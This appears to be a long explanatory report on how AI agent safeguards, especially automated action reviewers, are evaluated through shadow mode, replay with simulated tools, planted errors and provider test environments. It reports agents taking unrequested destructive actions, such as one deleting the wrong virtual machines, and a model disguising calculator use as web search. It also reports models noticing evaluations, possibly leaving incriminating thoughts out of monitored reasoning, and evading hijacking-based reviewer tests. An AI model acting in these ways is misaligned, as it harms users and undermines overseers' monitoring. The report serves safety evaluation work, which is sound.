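In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. A reviewer for the booking agent could make the same mistake if the traveller wrote "sort out the Denver trip" and the agent proposed cancelling it. Whoever judges the action later therefore needs the traveller's messages as well as the proposed click.

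The reviewer under test should also get the same information it will have in service. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' replies. When Anthropic included those, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions. Giving such a reviewer the full transcript in shadow mode would therefore not measure how well it works in service.

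Anthropic had strengthened the reviewer by August 2026, so the 17% figure describes an earlier version.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for OpenAI's Codex. Codex works in a sandbox where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. It has to ask permission for anything else, and a separate agent, Auto-review, approves or denies the request.

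In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which denied only seven. Even if all seven denials were correct, OpenAI would need about 143,000 actions at that rate to collect 100 correct denials, and the dangerous actions that Auto-review missed would still be hidden among the approvals.

Real use therefore provides plenty of evidence about false alarms but little about misses. Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests from March 2026 that users had approved. Some of the remaining 0.9% may have been dangerous requests that the users should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues measured the miss rate on synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contained too few dangerous situations. Auto-review blocked 90.3% of the synthetic overeager actions, a miss rate of 9.7%.

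This doesn't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better than Anthropic's, which missed 17%, because Anthropic tested its reviewer on real overeager actions. Anthropic's reviewer missed only 5.7% of synthetic cases, but those were attempts to steal data, which may be easier to recognise than a misunderstanding about consent.

The result also depends on what the testers count as dangerous. In synthetic attacks where planted instructions hijack the agent, Auto-review blocked 99.3% of attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data elsewhere. When the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. Most of the additional misses were actions that Auto-review rated as not serious enough to block, and the researchers often agreed with that rating.

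### When the request is ambiguous

Ji and colleagues tested Claude Code with deliberately ambiguous requests. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, of which 142 were unsafe, and Claude Code let through 81% of the unsafe ones.

| Actions | Unsafe | Let through | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by the reviewer | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| File edits that the reviewer never saw | 51 | 51 | 100% |
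| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The 81% figure measures the whole permission system, while Anthropic's 17% measures only the reviewer. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without review, on the grounds that users can check those edits through version control. But in this test, some of those files listed running jobs or stored data, so deleting a line could have the same effect as a dangerous command. Agents often edited these files when they couldn't find the command they expected, so such edits may be less common on a system that has those commands.

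Even on the actions it checked, the reviewer missed 70.3%. The main reason is probably that Ji and colleagues chose requests where things the user had authorised the agent to change were next to similar things that were off limits. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when a colleague's job has nearly the same name. The reviewer couldn't see the tools' replies, so it often had no way to check who owned a job. These cases mostly test the weakness Anthropic had found in its own misses, where the reviewer saw the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to.

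The two rates are therefore not directly comparable, as Ji and colleagues emphasise. Their labels also came from a language model, although a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 44. Higher stakes made the reviewer more cautious but not much more accurate. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% for requests about low-impact systems to 74.7% for those about high-impact systems, while its false alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

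A shadow log should include every action that changes something, even if the action never reaches the reviewer. If Ji and colleagues had logged only the reviewer's inputs, they would have missed 51 unsafe edits.

The miss rate can also change while the safeguard stays the same. For example, a reviewer might miss 17% of ordinary dangerous proposals and 70% of ambiguous ones. If 10% of the dangerous proposals are ambiguous, its overall miss rate is about 22%. If travellers start giving vaguer instructions and the ambiguous share rises to 30%, the miss rate rises to about 33%. A fixed set of canaries would not reveal this change, but shadow mode could, because it uses current requests.

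### Regrading flagged sessions

Researchers can also use real work to compare what happened under different safeguards, as Anthropic did with its flagged Claude Code sessions. The sessions dated from May and June 2026 and came only from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. A model regraded them, scoring the severity of each harm from 0 (easily reversed on the user's own machine) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). Deleting rows from a live database scored 7. A separate score measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

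The rates given earlier, 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% with the automated reviewer, count sessions in which unrequested harm scored at least 7. The rate was lower with the automated reviewer at every level of severity.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they could mislead. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and 50 flagged sessions in each mode involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 794 manual sessions and 2,083 automated ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes had done equal harm. The automated reviewer lets the agent work for longer without interruption, which may lead to more flags. If the systems instead flagged automated sessions less often than manual ones, the reviewer's advantage would be larger than the published figures suggest.

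The flagged sessions also can't reveal harm that the safety systems missed. Anthropic does not give the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

A fairer comparison would include a random sample of unflagged sessions from each mode. If the developer graded one unflagged session in 1,000, each harmful session found would represent about 1,000. The sample would have to be large, because a single harmful session could change the result considerably.

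### Silent trials in medicine

Hospitals have used shadow mode for years under the name "silent trial". An AI model makes predictions about current patients, but their doctors don't see the predictions, so the model can't affect anyone's care.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. It measured the model's accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen kidney that needs surgery than to one that doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on earlier patients but 0.50 in the silent trial, where it labelled every kidney as needing surgery.

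The researchers noticed that the new patients were younger and more often had the problem on the right side. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the image format. The model had learned from JPEG files, but the new images were PNGs. Converting them to JPEG raised the score to 0.85. After the researchers retrained the model on both sets of patients, it scored 0.91 in a second silent trial.

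A reviewer for the booking agent could fail in a similar way. If the travel agency changed its date format from "14 March" to "03/14", the software might stop passing the date to the reviewer correctly. A test with stored examples in the old format would still pass, but shadow mode would send the new format through the software that handles real bookings.

Silent trials also find problems with recent language-model agents. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a three-month silent trial of an agent that detects side effects of cancer treatment in doctors' notes. The agent did worse than it had on past notes, which they attribute to changes in how doctors wrote and in the mix of patients.

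Even in medicine, the method isn't standardised. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* identified 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025 and found no formal guidelines for conducting them. Far more of the studies reported technical scores than checked the model's output against what was actually true of the patients. A group called Project CANAIRI is now writing guidance, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

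Silent trials can also be slow. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* found that they lasted 4.4 months on average for hospital systems that predict when a patient will get worse. Anthropic changed its reviewer substantially between April and August 2026, so a trial that long might have ended just as the version being tested went out of use.

A silent trial also can't show how people respond to a tool, because they never see its output. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent deployment can reveal technical faults and delays but can't establish whether a tool reduces doctors' workload. Likewise, shadow mode can't show whether travellers read the confirmation prompt less carefully once they know a reviewer has checked the purchase.

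### A blocked purchase has no outcome

In the kidney trial, doctors treated the infants as usual, so the researchers could later see which infants had needed surgery, whatever the model had predicted. But a developer who runs a new reviewer in shadow mode alongside the old one learns the outcome only of purchases that go ahead. If the old reviewer blocks a ticket purchase, the developer can't find out whether the travel agency would have refunded the ticket. The old reviewer blocks the proposals it rates most dangerous, so the missing outcomes are often the ones the developer most needs.

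The developer can still ask the traveller whether the ticket was the right one. The answer may show whether the agent misunderstood the request, but not how much money the traveller would have lost.

When an action affects only a computer that the developer controls, software can try it first and undo it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that saves a copy of a coding agent's workspace, runs the proposed command in the workspace and gives a reviewer a summary of the effects. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the saved copy. This helps when the text of a command doesn't show what it will do. For example, `make clean` deletes temporary files in one project but could delete the source code in another.

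In tests where a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm under Caper, compared with at least 35.3% under each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1.0% of the matching harmless tasks. One of the six systems was Anthropic's reviewer, but it ran on an OpenAI model, so its result doesn't measure the product Anthropic's customers use.

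Caper can't undo anything that leaves the computer, so it disconnects the network and records attempted connections. It could show that the booking agent had tried to contact a payment server, but not whether the payment would have gone through or whether the agency would have returned the money. The developer needs a test account or help from the provider to find that out.

Some outcomes also go unobserved when a person and a model make decisions together. If the reviewer and the traveller both check each purchase, the developer can't see what would have happened with only one of them. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) proposes repeating a random share of tasks with the person alone or the agent alone, with more repeats where the evidence is weakest. In the medical data it analyses, doctors with AI help did better than doctors alone but not better than the AI alone. Comparing them only with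 unaided doctors would not have shown the second result.

### Steps after the first disagreement

Suppose the old and new reviewers first disagree on the agent's fifth step, which the old one allowed and the new one would have blocked. The new reviewer's verdicts on the first five steps are on proposals it would also have received in service. Everything the agent proposed afterwards followed from a step the new reviewer would have prevented, so it might never have received those proposals. The developer should score its verdicts on them separately.

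The record also doesn't show what the agent would have done after being blocked. It might have found a safer route, asked the traveller or looked for a way around the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of Auto-review's denials. Claude Code hands control back to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session.

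The agent's response determines how disruptive false alarms are. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 100 reviewed actions has about a 33% chance of at least one false alarm, if they occur independently. The agent may then recover with a single retry or abandon the booking, and the developer can't learn which until the new reviewer's decisions take effect.

An agent in shadow mode reaches this limit sooner. If the software withholds the click on "Pay", no confirmation page appears, and the developer can't see whether the agent would also have booked a hotel for the wrong month. The developer can regenerate the rest of the session with simulated replies, but those are guesses about what the service would have done.

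Randomised trials can also measure how a review affects later steps. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) sent each proposed tool call to a reviewer with 50% probability and otherwise carried it out directly. They then compared final task outcomes, which include the effect of each review on everything the agent did afterwards. In a simulated phone environment, reviewing calls to a tool that converts dates and times raised the final score by an estimated 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 12.6).

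The researchers checked the method in a simulated shop. They used 2,280 randomised runs to estimate the benefit of nine rules about which calls to review, then tried each rule directly in 456 further runs. For eight of the nine rules, the measured benefit fell within the estimated interval.

All these experiments used simulations with fairly small models, and the estimates were least precise for tools that agents rarely used. A booking agent may search dozens of times for each purchase, so the effect of reviewing purchases would probably be among the hardest to measure. The method also requires some actions to go ahead without the review under test. This is acceptable for flight searches, but the existing reviewer would have to check every non-refundable ticket purchase in both groups, so the trial could measure only what an additional review contributes.

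## Replaying recorded traffic with simulated tools

Replay tests a new agent or safeguard on sessions that have already ended. The developer cuts off a recorded session at some point and lets the new version continue from there. The traveller is no longer in the session, and nothing the new version does reaches the travel agency. The developer can reuse the same sessions for each later version, whereas a reviewer in shadow mode can judge only the requests that customers happen to make while it is running.

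The developer can replay a reviewer by showing it a stored purchase request with the traveller's messages and recording its verdict. Replaying an agent is harder because the new agent may take an action the old one didn't, and the recording contains no response to that action. If the old agent went straight to the checkout and the new one opens the fare rules first, something has to supply the fare rules. OpenAI's main study of replay used ordinary chat, where the problem is smaller because the model often answers without using tools.

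### Deployment Simulation, step by step

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI published in June 2026. It forecasts how often a new model will misbehave once people use it, for example by inventing the result of a tool call. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. The researchers used only conversations whose owners allow OpenAI to learn from their data, and software first removed account identifiers and personal details.
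2. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message, and delete the old model's reply and everything after it.
3. Have the new model write a fresh reply.
4. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Then have a grading model, with fixed instructions, label every reply for each known kind. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

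The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, the API, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so its rates describe only the remaining traffic.

Removing personal details would take more care with bookings. If software deleted the names and dates, the reviewer could not tell if a ticket was for the wrong person or the wrong day. The developer would have to substitute invented names and dates, and use the same ones in the traveller's messages and the purchase.

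For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They filed the second and final set, from an improved simulation, on 20 April, after the release but a day before they first looked at the real rates. They then corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing their forecasts with.

### How good the forecasts were

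OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care more about whether a problem will get better or worse. Williams and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). This is a small sample, and three of the difficult prompts' six errors concerned extremist content, where the prompts had led to no unsafe replies from any of the models and so predicted no change. When smaller changes are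 included, replay was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

Replay did less well against the simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. Replay came closer to the actual rate in 11 of the 20 categories and was no better on average. The rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and replay came closer in 8 of those. Replay is thus most useful when the new version misbehaves at a different rate, but the tester doesn't know beforehand whether it will.

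The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Replay could still have given the first warning of this behaviour, which appeared with GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that model's release, the automated search found calculator hacking, even though the model that produced the original conversations had not introduced it.

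To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. This ensured that the users' messages were the right ones, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulation. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that ran the model differently from the live product, and they have since fixed that software.

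The developer of the booking agent can use this check by replaying the current reviewer on the recorded cases it handled before replaying a new one. If the current reviewer blocked 5% of purchases in service but blocks 9% in replay, something is wrong with the replay, and it is too early to judge the new reviewer.

### Inventing the tools' replies

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, each depending on files, servers and networks that have changed since the session was recorded. Recreating them all is often infeasible. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the leaks or damage that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI describes using real tools in a replay as "potentially dangerous" and instead uses a tool simulator, a second language model that makes up the reply to each call.

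Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4. They let GPT-5.5 redo the last part of each session, with GPT-5.4 playing the tools. The simulator could draw on four resources, some of which a booking agent's developer could match:

| Resource | Use | Equivalent for the booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| The original session | Gives a repeated call the same reply, including errors and timeouts | The pages and prices that the old agent saw |
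| The code as it stood at the time, in a container | Runs commands that need nothing from outside | None, since the travel agency's booking system is not available to copy |
| A database of past tool calls and replies | Shows what a reply usually looks like | Replies from other travellers' sessions |
| Read-only connections to network services | Shows what a network request would probably have returned | Current fare rules and prices |

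Reproducing the errors is important because agents often misbehave when a tool fails unexpectedly. If every simulated payment page loaded immediately, testers would miss the cases where an agent gets stuck at the checkout and looks for another way to pay.

A judge, also based on GPT-5.4, tested how realistic the simulations were. It saw the start of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with all four, compared with 50% for random guessing.

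This result means that the judge couldn't tell the endings apart, but the simulated replies could still be wrong. If the simulator invented a page in the agency's usual wording that promised a full refund on a nonrefundable fare, nothing in the wording would reveal the error to the judge. The result also depends on which model is the judge. In OpenAI's later replays, which used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, simulated endings won about 42% of the time, though the sessions and agents had also changed.

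Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a more direct check. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own Codex sessions, the rates were close to those in the real sessions, though the difference was only just within the margin of error.

### Whether the model notices

Recorded conversations contain real requests, so a model has less reason to suspect a test than it does with an invented canary. Williams and colleagues gave complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as evaluations, compared with between 98.9% and 100% for six groups of conventional tests. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

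The results for agents with simulated tools are less reassuring than those for chats. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay of 54,218 internal Codex tasks in which a monitor searched the agents' written reasoning for signs that they suspected an evaluation. It found such signs in 9.6% of GPT-6 Astra's sessions and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but in only 0.76% of the original sessions. Several models had produced the original sessions, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. OpenAI considers the judge's guesses, which were wrong 42.6% of the time in this replay, a better guide. A developer replaying a booking agent should still measure suspicion for each new model rather than rely on the 5% figure.

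### Two replays before release

In the same replay, a monitor flagged Astra 34 times for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73 times. Serious misbehaviour meant an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and it remained when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had voiced suspicion.

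Some of the improvement could also come from Astra leaving out incriminating thoughts rather than behaving better. The monitor judged the models by their written reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra is less likely than Sol to write such thoughts down. A tester of safeguards against irreversible actions can avoid much of this problem by grading the proposed action, since a ticket for 14 April is wrong whatever the agent wrote before choosing it.

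OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes an earlier replay, which predicted that Sol would take seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of employees' real sessions found increases of similar size. In one real session, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, chose three others without asking, and ran a destructive cleanup on those. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost. An agent would make the same mistake if it couldn't find the Denver trip it was supposed to cancel and cancelled the Dallas trip instead.

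The same document shows that the test software can change too. OpenAI had changed its simulation so much since making the GPT-5.5 forecasts that it could no longer fairly compare them with the model's real rates. A developer who wants to compare this year's replay with last year's has to keep the old software, grader and recordings, or run both versions of the agent through the new ones.

### Replaying a session with a new safeguard

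Replay can also test a safeguard on an agent that has already misbehaved. Before letting employees use its long-running model again, OpenAI reran a small set of internal sessions in which the model had done something wrong, with new safeguards in place. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than had been caught before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, though it published no counts. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which timed out before it ran. A tester who scores commands by what they would have done, rather than what they did, might call that miss serious.

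OpenAI notes that an agent doesn't always repeat its mistake when rerun, partly by chance and partly because the reconstruction is imperfect. The tester therefore has to count attempts, as with canary tasks.

Showing the stored action directly to the reviewer avoids this uncertainty, because the action is the same every time. Rerunning the agent lets the tester see what it does after the new reviewer blocks a purchase, which shadow mode can't show. The agent might ask the traveller, find the right flight or try to get around the block. However, the travel agency's side of the replay is invented, and as in shadow mode, the tester can't learn what a blocked purchase would really have cost.

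### Supplying rare events

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The limit comes from sample size. If something happens once in 200,000 messages, a replay of 200,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one case, and a replay of about 600,000 has a 95% chance. One or two cases would give only a rough idea of the rate. Many irreversible mistakes may be rarer than one in 200,000. A company with 5,000 bookings a month would also need ten years to record 600,000 bookings.

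Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the risky sessions and correcting for it afterwards. If group *k* makes up a share *w<sub>k</sub>* of real traffic and fails at a rate *r<sub>k</sub>* in replay, the overall rate is

*r* = Σ *w<sub>k</sub>* *r<sub>k</sub>*

Suppose 1% of travellers have two similar trips booked, and the agent cancels the wrong one in 1 of every 2,000 such sessions. If it never does so in other sessions, the overall rate is 1 in 200,000. A random sample of 200,000 sessions would contain about one case, while 200,000 replays from the risky group would contain about 100. But the developer has to know which group is risky, and failures in sessions that look ordinary remain as hard to find.

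A tester can measure how well the reviewer catches mistakes by planting them in the recordings, without waiting for the agent to make them. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot that inserted failures of differing severity into real coding sessions and showed them to Anthropic's automated reviewer. The reviewer's miss rate on these attacks, which included data theft and threats to safety work, fell from 12% to 7%.

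For the booking agent, the tester could take a recorded session in which a traveller asked for 14 March and change the final purchase to 14 April. The traveller's messages and the searches remain real, so the tester has to invent much less than when writing a canary from scratch. The tester also has to change any step that would reveal the edit. If the agent searches for March flights and then pays for an April flight it never looked at, the reviewer may react to that inconsistency rather than to the wrong date.

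Apollo Research also found it hard to decide whether a reviewer should step in as soon as the agent introduces a risky change or only when the agent runs or publishes it. The choice affects the score. For example, typing the wrong month into a search form does no harm, so a reviewer that allows this and later blocks the payment has not missed anything.

Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find the reviewer's weak points and were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted. Planting errors that copy the agent's own mistakes would give a more relevant rate, which the tester could multiply by the agent's error rate in replay. If the agent proposes 50 wrong-date purchases in 100,000 replayed sessions and the reviewer misses 7% of similar planted ones, about 3.5 per 100,000 sessions would get past the reviewer.

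Recordings also have to contain whatever the new reviewer looks at. Anthropic's strengthened reviewer, for example, sees whether a code repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work. An old recording without these details would put the new reviewer at a disadvantage, so it is prudent to record more than the current reviewer uses.

Apollo Research expects to repeat such tests when a developer releases a new version of a reviewer or when the agents that the reviewer monitors become more dangerous. Replay is well suited to catching both changes.

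### A recording shows the service as it was

Replay is much weaker when the change is on the other side of the checkout.

| Change since the recording | What replay shows |
|---|---|
| The agent runs on a new model | The new agent's proposals |
| The reviewer has a new model or new instructions | The new reviewer's verdicts |
| Travellers write vaguer requests | Nothing, unless the recordings are recent |
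| The "Pay" button becomes "Book now" | The old button, so the confirmation prompt appears as before |
| The agency refunds cancelled fares as credit only | The old refund |

In the last two cases, the safeguard passes a test that it would fail on the live site. Improving the tool simulator doesn't help by itself, because the simulator then imitates the old site more accurately. The guessing game can't reveal the problem either, because the real ending it uses for comparison comes from the same old session.

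Using recent recordings shortens the delay. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour often varied more over the weeks of a single model's use than between one model and the next, and they suggest sampling from the most recent traffic. The models' instructions also changed during those weeks, which makes the comparison uncertain. For a booking agent, recent recordings also include a recent version of the checkout page. A developer whose agent is in daily use could compare the pages in this week's recordings with last month's and notice the new button without sending the agency any extra requests, but by then some travellers may already have bought tickets without seeing a prompt.

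A read-only connection to the live service lets the simulator look up the current fare rules when the replayed agent requests them. If the rules now allow only credit, the reviewer receives the new text and the tester can see whether the reviewer reacts to the change. The connection must not be able to change anything on the service, which is hard to guarantee on sites where opening a link can do so.

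Mixing old sessions with current data also causes problems. If a traveller asked in February for a flight on 14 March under $400 and the developer replays the session in June, the live site no longer sells that flight. The simulator can return the old search results, or the developer can move every date in the session forward, although the $400 limit may no longer make sense for the new dates. After the agent makes a simulated purchase, the live site will show no booking, so the simulator has to record the purchase and use that record instead of the live booking data.

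Even a perfect read-only connection to a booking agency's live site can't show what happens when the agent submits a booking. The agency may have started charging cards immediately instead of holding the seat for a day, without mentioning the change on any page. The simulator's response would have to be a guess, and the best evidence for it would be recordings made before the change.

### What outsiders can do with public data

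Most private recordings are available only to the company that runs the agent. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with recent OpenAI models and compared the results with the models' real rates of misbehaviour.

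The forecasts were less accurate but still informative. In the closely related analysis by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, but withholding it from the grader increased the error for misaligned behaviour only from 2.5 to 3.1.

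Public data also allows comparisons that no company could make with its private records. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing alignment, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. They acknowledge that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models.

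WildChat is a poor substitute for agent traffic. About two thirds of the replayed conversations had at most two user messages, and few resembled long tasks with tools. In the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Sheahan and Carroll call for public recordings of agents at work, collected with consent and screened for private data.

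Until such recordings exist, an outsider who wants to test a booking agent's safeguards by replay has to make their own, for example by running the agent on a test account and saving every page and reply. A few hundred recorded sessions would be enough for planting wrong dates and comparing two versions of a reviewer. They would not show how often real travellers have problems, because the tester would have written all the requests.

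## What service providers can offer, and on what terms

In a replay, the tool simulator can only estimate how the travel agency would respond to a purchase. The agency knows how it would respond and can help in ways that outsiders cannot. It could mark a booking as a test, run a practice copy of its systems, refund the purchase, recognise a tester's agent, or warn testers before the checkout changes. Banks and stock exchanges have long had arrangements of this kind. Shops and travel sites rarely offer them to people whose agents buy from them, and some forbid the automated visits that a test requires.

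### Test flags

A test flag marks an order so that the systems handling it don't treat it as real. Getting every system to comply is hard because a single flight booking passes through the agency, a payment processor, a bank, the airline and the programs that send emails and count sales. If the airline's system ignores the flag, it holds a real seat for an invented passenger. Suppose six systems handle each booking, and each honours the flag 99% of the time, independently of the others. About 6 test bookings in 100 would then have some real effect.

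Stock exchanges reduce this risk by using the stock symbol itself as the mark. Nasdaq lists invented shares such as ZVZZT, and its public directory has a column identifying them as test issues. Trading firms can send orders for ZVZZT over their normal connections, and anyone who receives the prices can filter them out. A system can't drop the mark when it passes on an order, because the order needs a symbol. In the 2017 incident, the test prices appeared under real symbols such as Apple's, so a filter for test symbols would not have caught them.

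A travel agency could similarly list an invented flight from Boston to Denver with unlimited seats. Tests wouldn't take seats from real travellers, but the agency would have to hide the flight from them, and the reviewer might notice that the airline doesn't exist.

Filters can also remove real data. In 2016 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined Citigroup $7 million because the bank had omitted 26,810 real trades from its reports to the regulator over 15 years. Its software had treated some real branch codes as test codes.

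### Where a sandbox differs from the live service

Stripe, which processes card payments for online shops, gives each shop a sandbox. The shop's software makes the same requests as usual but with a test key, and no bank or card network receives them. Stripe supplies card numbers for the purpose. One always succeeds, another always fails for lack of funds, and a third leads to a dispute with the supposed customer. Stripe's documentation lists several differences from the live service:

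| | Sandbox | Live service |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a payment succeeds | Depends on which test card the shop uses | Depends on the bank, the card network and fraud checks |
| Identity checks | Stripe verifies nobody | Stripe checks documents |
| Request limit | Lower | Higher |
| Retries when the shop's server misses a payment notice | Three, over a few hours | Repeated for up to three days |

The last difference could mislead someone testing a safeguard against paying twice. If the shop's server is down for a day, the sandbox stops sending the notice and the order stays unpaid in the shop's records. On the live service, the notice would arrive late and the order would change to paid. A safeguard that checks the order's status before allowing a second payment could behave differently in the sandbox than on the live service.

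The sandbox also belongs to the shop, so a customer of the travel agency can't switch its checkout into test mode. The agency would have to build a test version of its own site that uses the sandbox. Shops can't easily test on the live site instead, because Stripe's agreement forbids them to test live payments with real card details.

A provider can release each change to its sandbox and its live service at the same time, and publish the version number each is running. A tester could then at least check whether the two were running the same software that day, although no provider can make a sandbox behave exactly like a service full of other customers.

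### Reversing a purchase afterwards

A purchase doesn't need a flag if the provider can undo it. Travel agencies can usually void a ticket on the day they issue it, before they settle the payment with the airline. A tester who has an agreement with the agency could buy a real ticket through the ordinary checkout and have the agency void it that evening. GitHub's clean-up after AISI's runs was also a reversal, but nobody had arranged it beforehand.

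Reversing a purchase can hurt anyone who has already acted on it. After the crash of 6 May 2010, US exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices more than 60% away from earlier ones. A trader who had bought a share in one of those trades and resold it in a trade that wasn't cancelled owed a share they didn't have. A reversal can also come too late to help, as when a ticket is voided after a traveller has seen that the flight is full and taken the train.

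Some shops let testers cancel orders for little or no money without a prior agreement. According to Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), the company generally charges a card only once an order enters the shipping process, so a tester who cancels within minutes will probably pay nothing. But Amazon also reserves the right to cancel orders and close accounts at its discretion, so it can reverse a test purchase but is not obliged to.

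### Identifying agents and announcing changes

A provider that wants to treat test traffic separately must first recognise it. Amazon requires every agent to put the word "Agent" and its name in the user-agent string, a line of text that accompanies each web request. Any program can write any name there, so a provider can rely on the string only when the program's operator is honest.

A newer method, Web Bot Auth, uses digital signatures. The agent's developer publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. The agent signs parts of each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way. The signature proves who sent the request but doesn't show whether it is a test, so a tester would still need to register a separate key or account for tests.

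If providers gave advance notice of changes, testers would know when to retest. Amazon's announcement to sellers gave such notice of new rules requiring agents to identify themselves, follow a new policy and leave on request. PPC Land dates the change to 4 March 2026. Amazon's conditions for shoppers, however, allow it to change the site and the terms at any time. ConductAtlas, an outside service, keeps a dated copy of Amazon's clause on agents in *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*. It also alerts subscribers when a company's terms change, but it can't warn them of upcoming changes to a site's interface, such as a moved button.

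### Amazon's terms and the methods of testing

Amazon doesn't sell our traveller's flight, but its terms are unusually explicit about agents. ConductAtlas labels the clause unique among the 352 platforms it tracks. It defines an agent as any software that acts autonomously or semi-autonomously for a person, which probably includes a test script as well as an AI model. The clause obstructs most ways of testing on the live site:

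| Method | Terms it would run into |
|---|---|
| Test account | The agent must identify itself, must not imitate human typing and must not solve captchas. The licence covers only personal, non-commercial use. |
| Read-only probe | The licence excludes robots and the collection of product listings or prices. |
| Canary task with interception | The same terms as for a test account. Blocking the last request on the tester's own computer adds no obvious breach. |
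| Replay | The replay itself doesn't visit Amazon, but these terms govern the visits that produced the recordings. |

The terms also forbid false email addresses and impersonation, in a passage about reviews and messages. Posting a review from a test account with an invented name would clearly violate these rules, while using the account only to shop would be a less clear violation.

A tester who follows all these rules must identify the agent in every request. Amazon may then block the agent or show it something different from what customers' agents see.

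### Amazon against Perplexity

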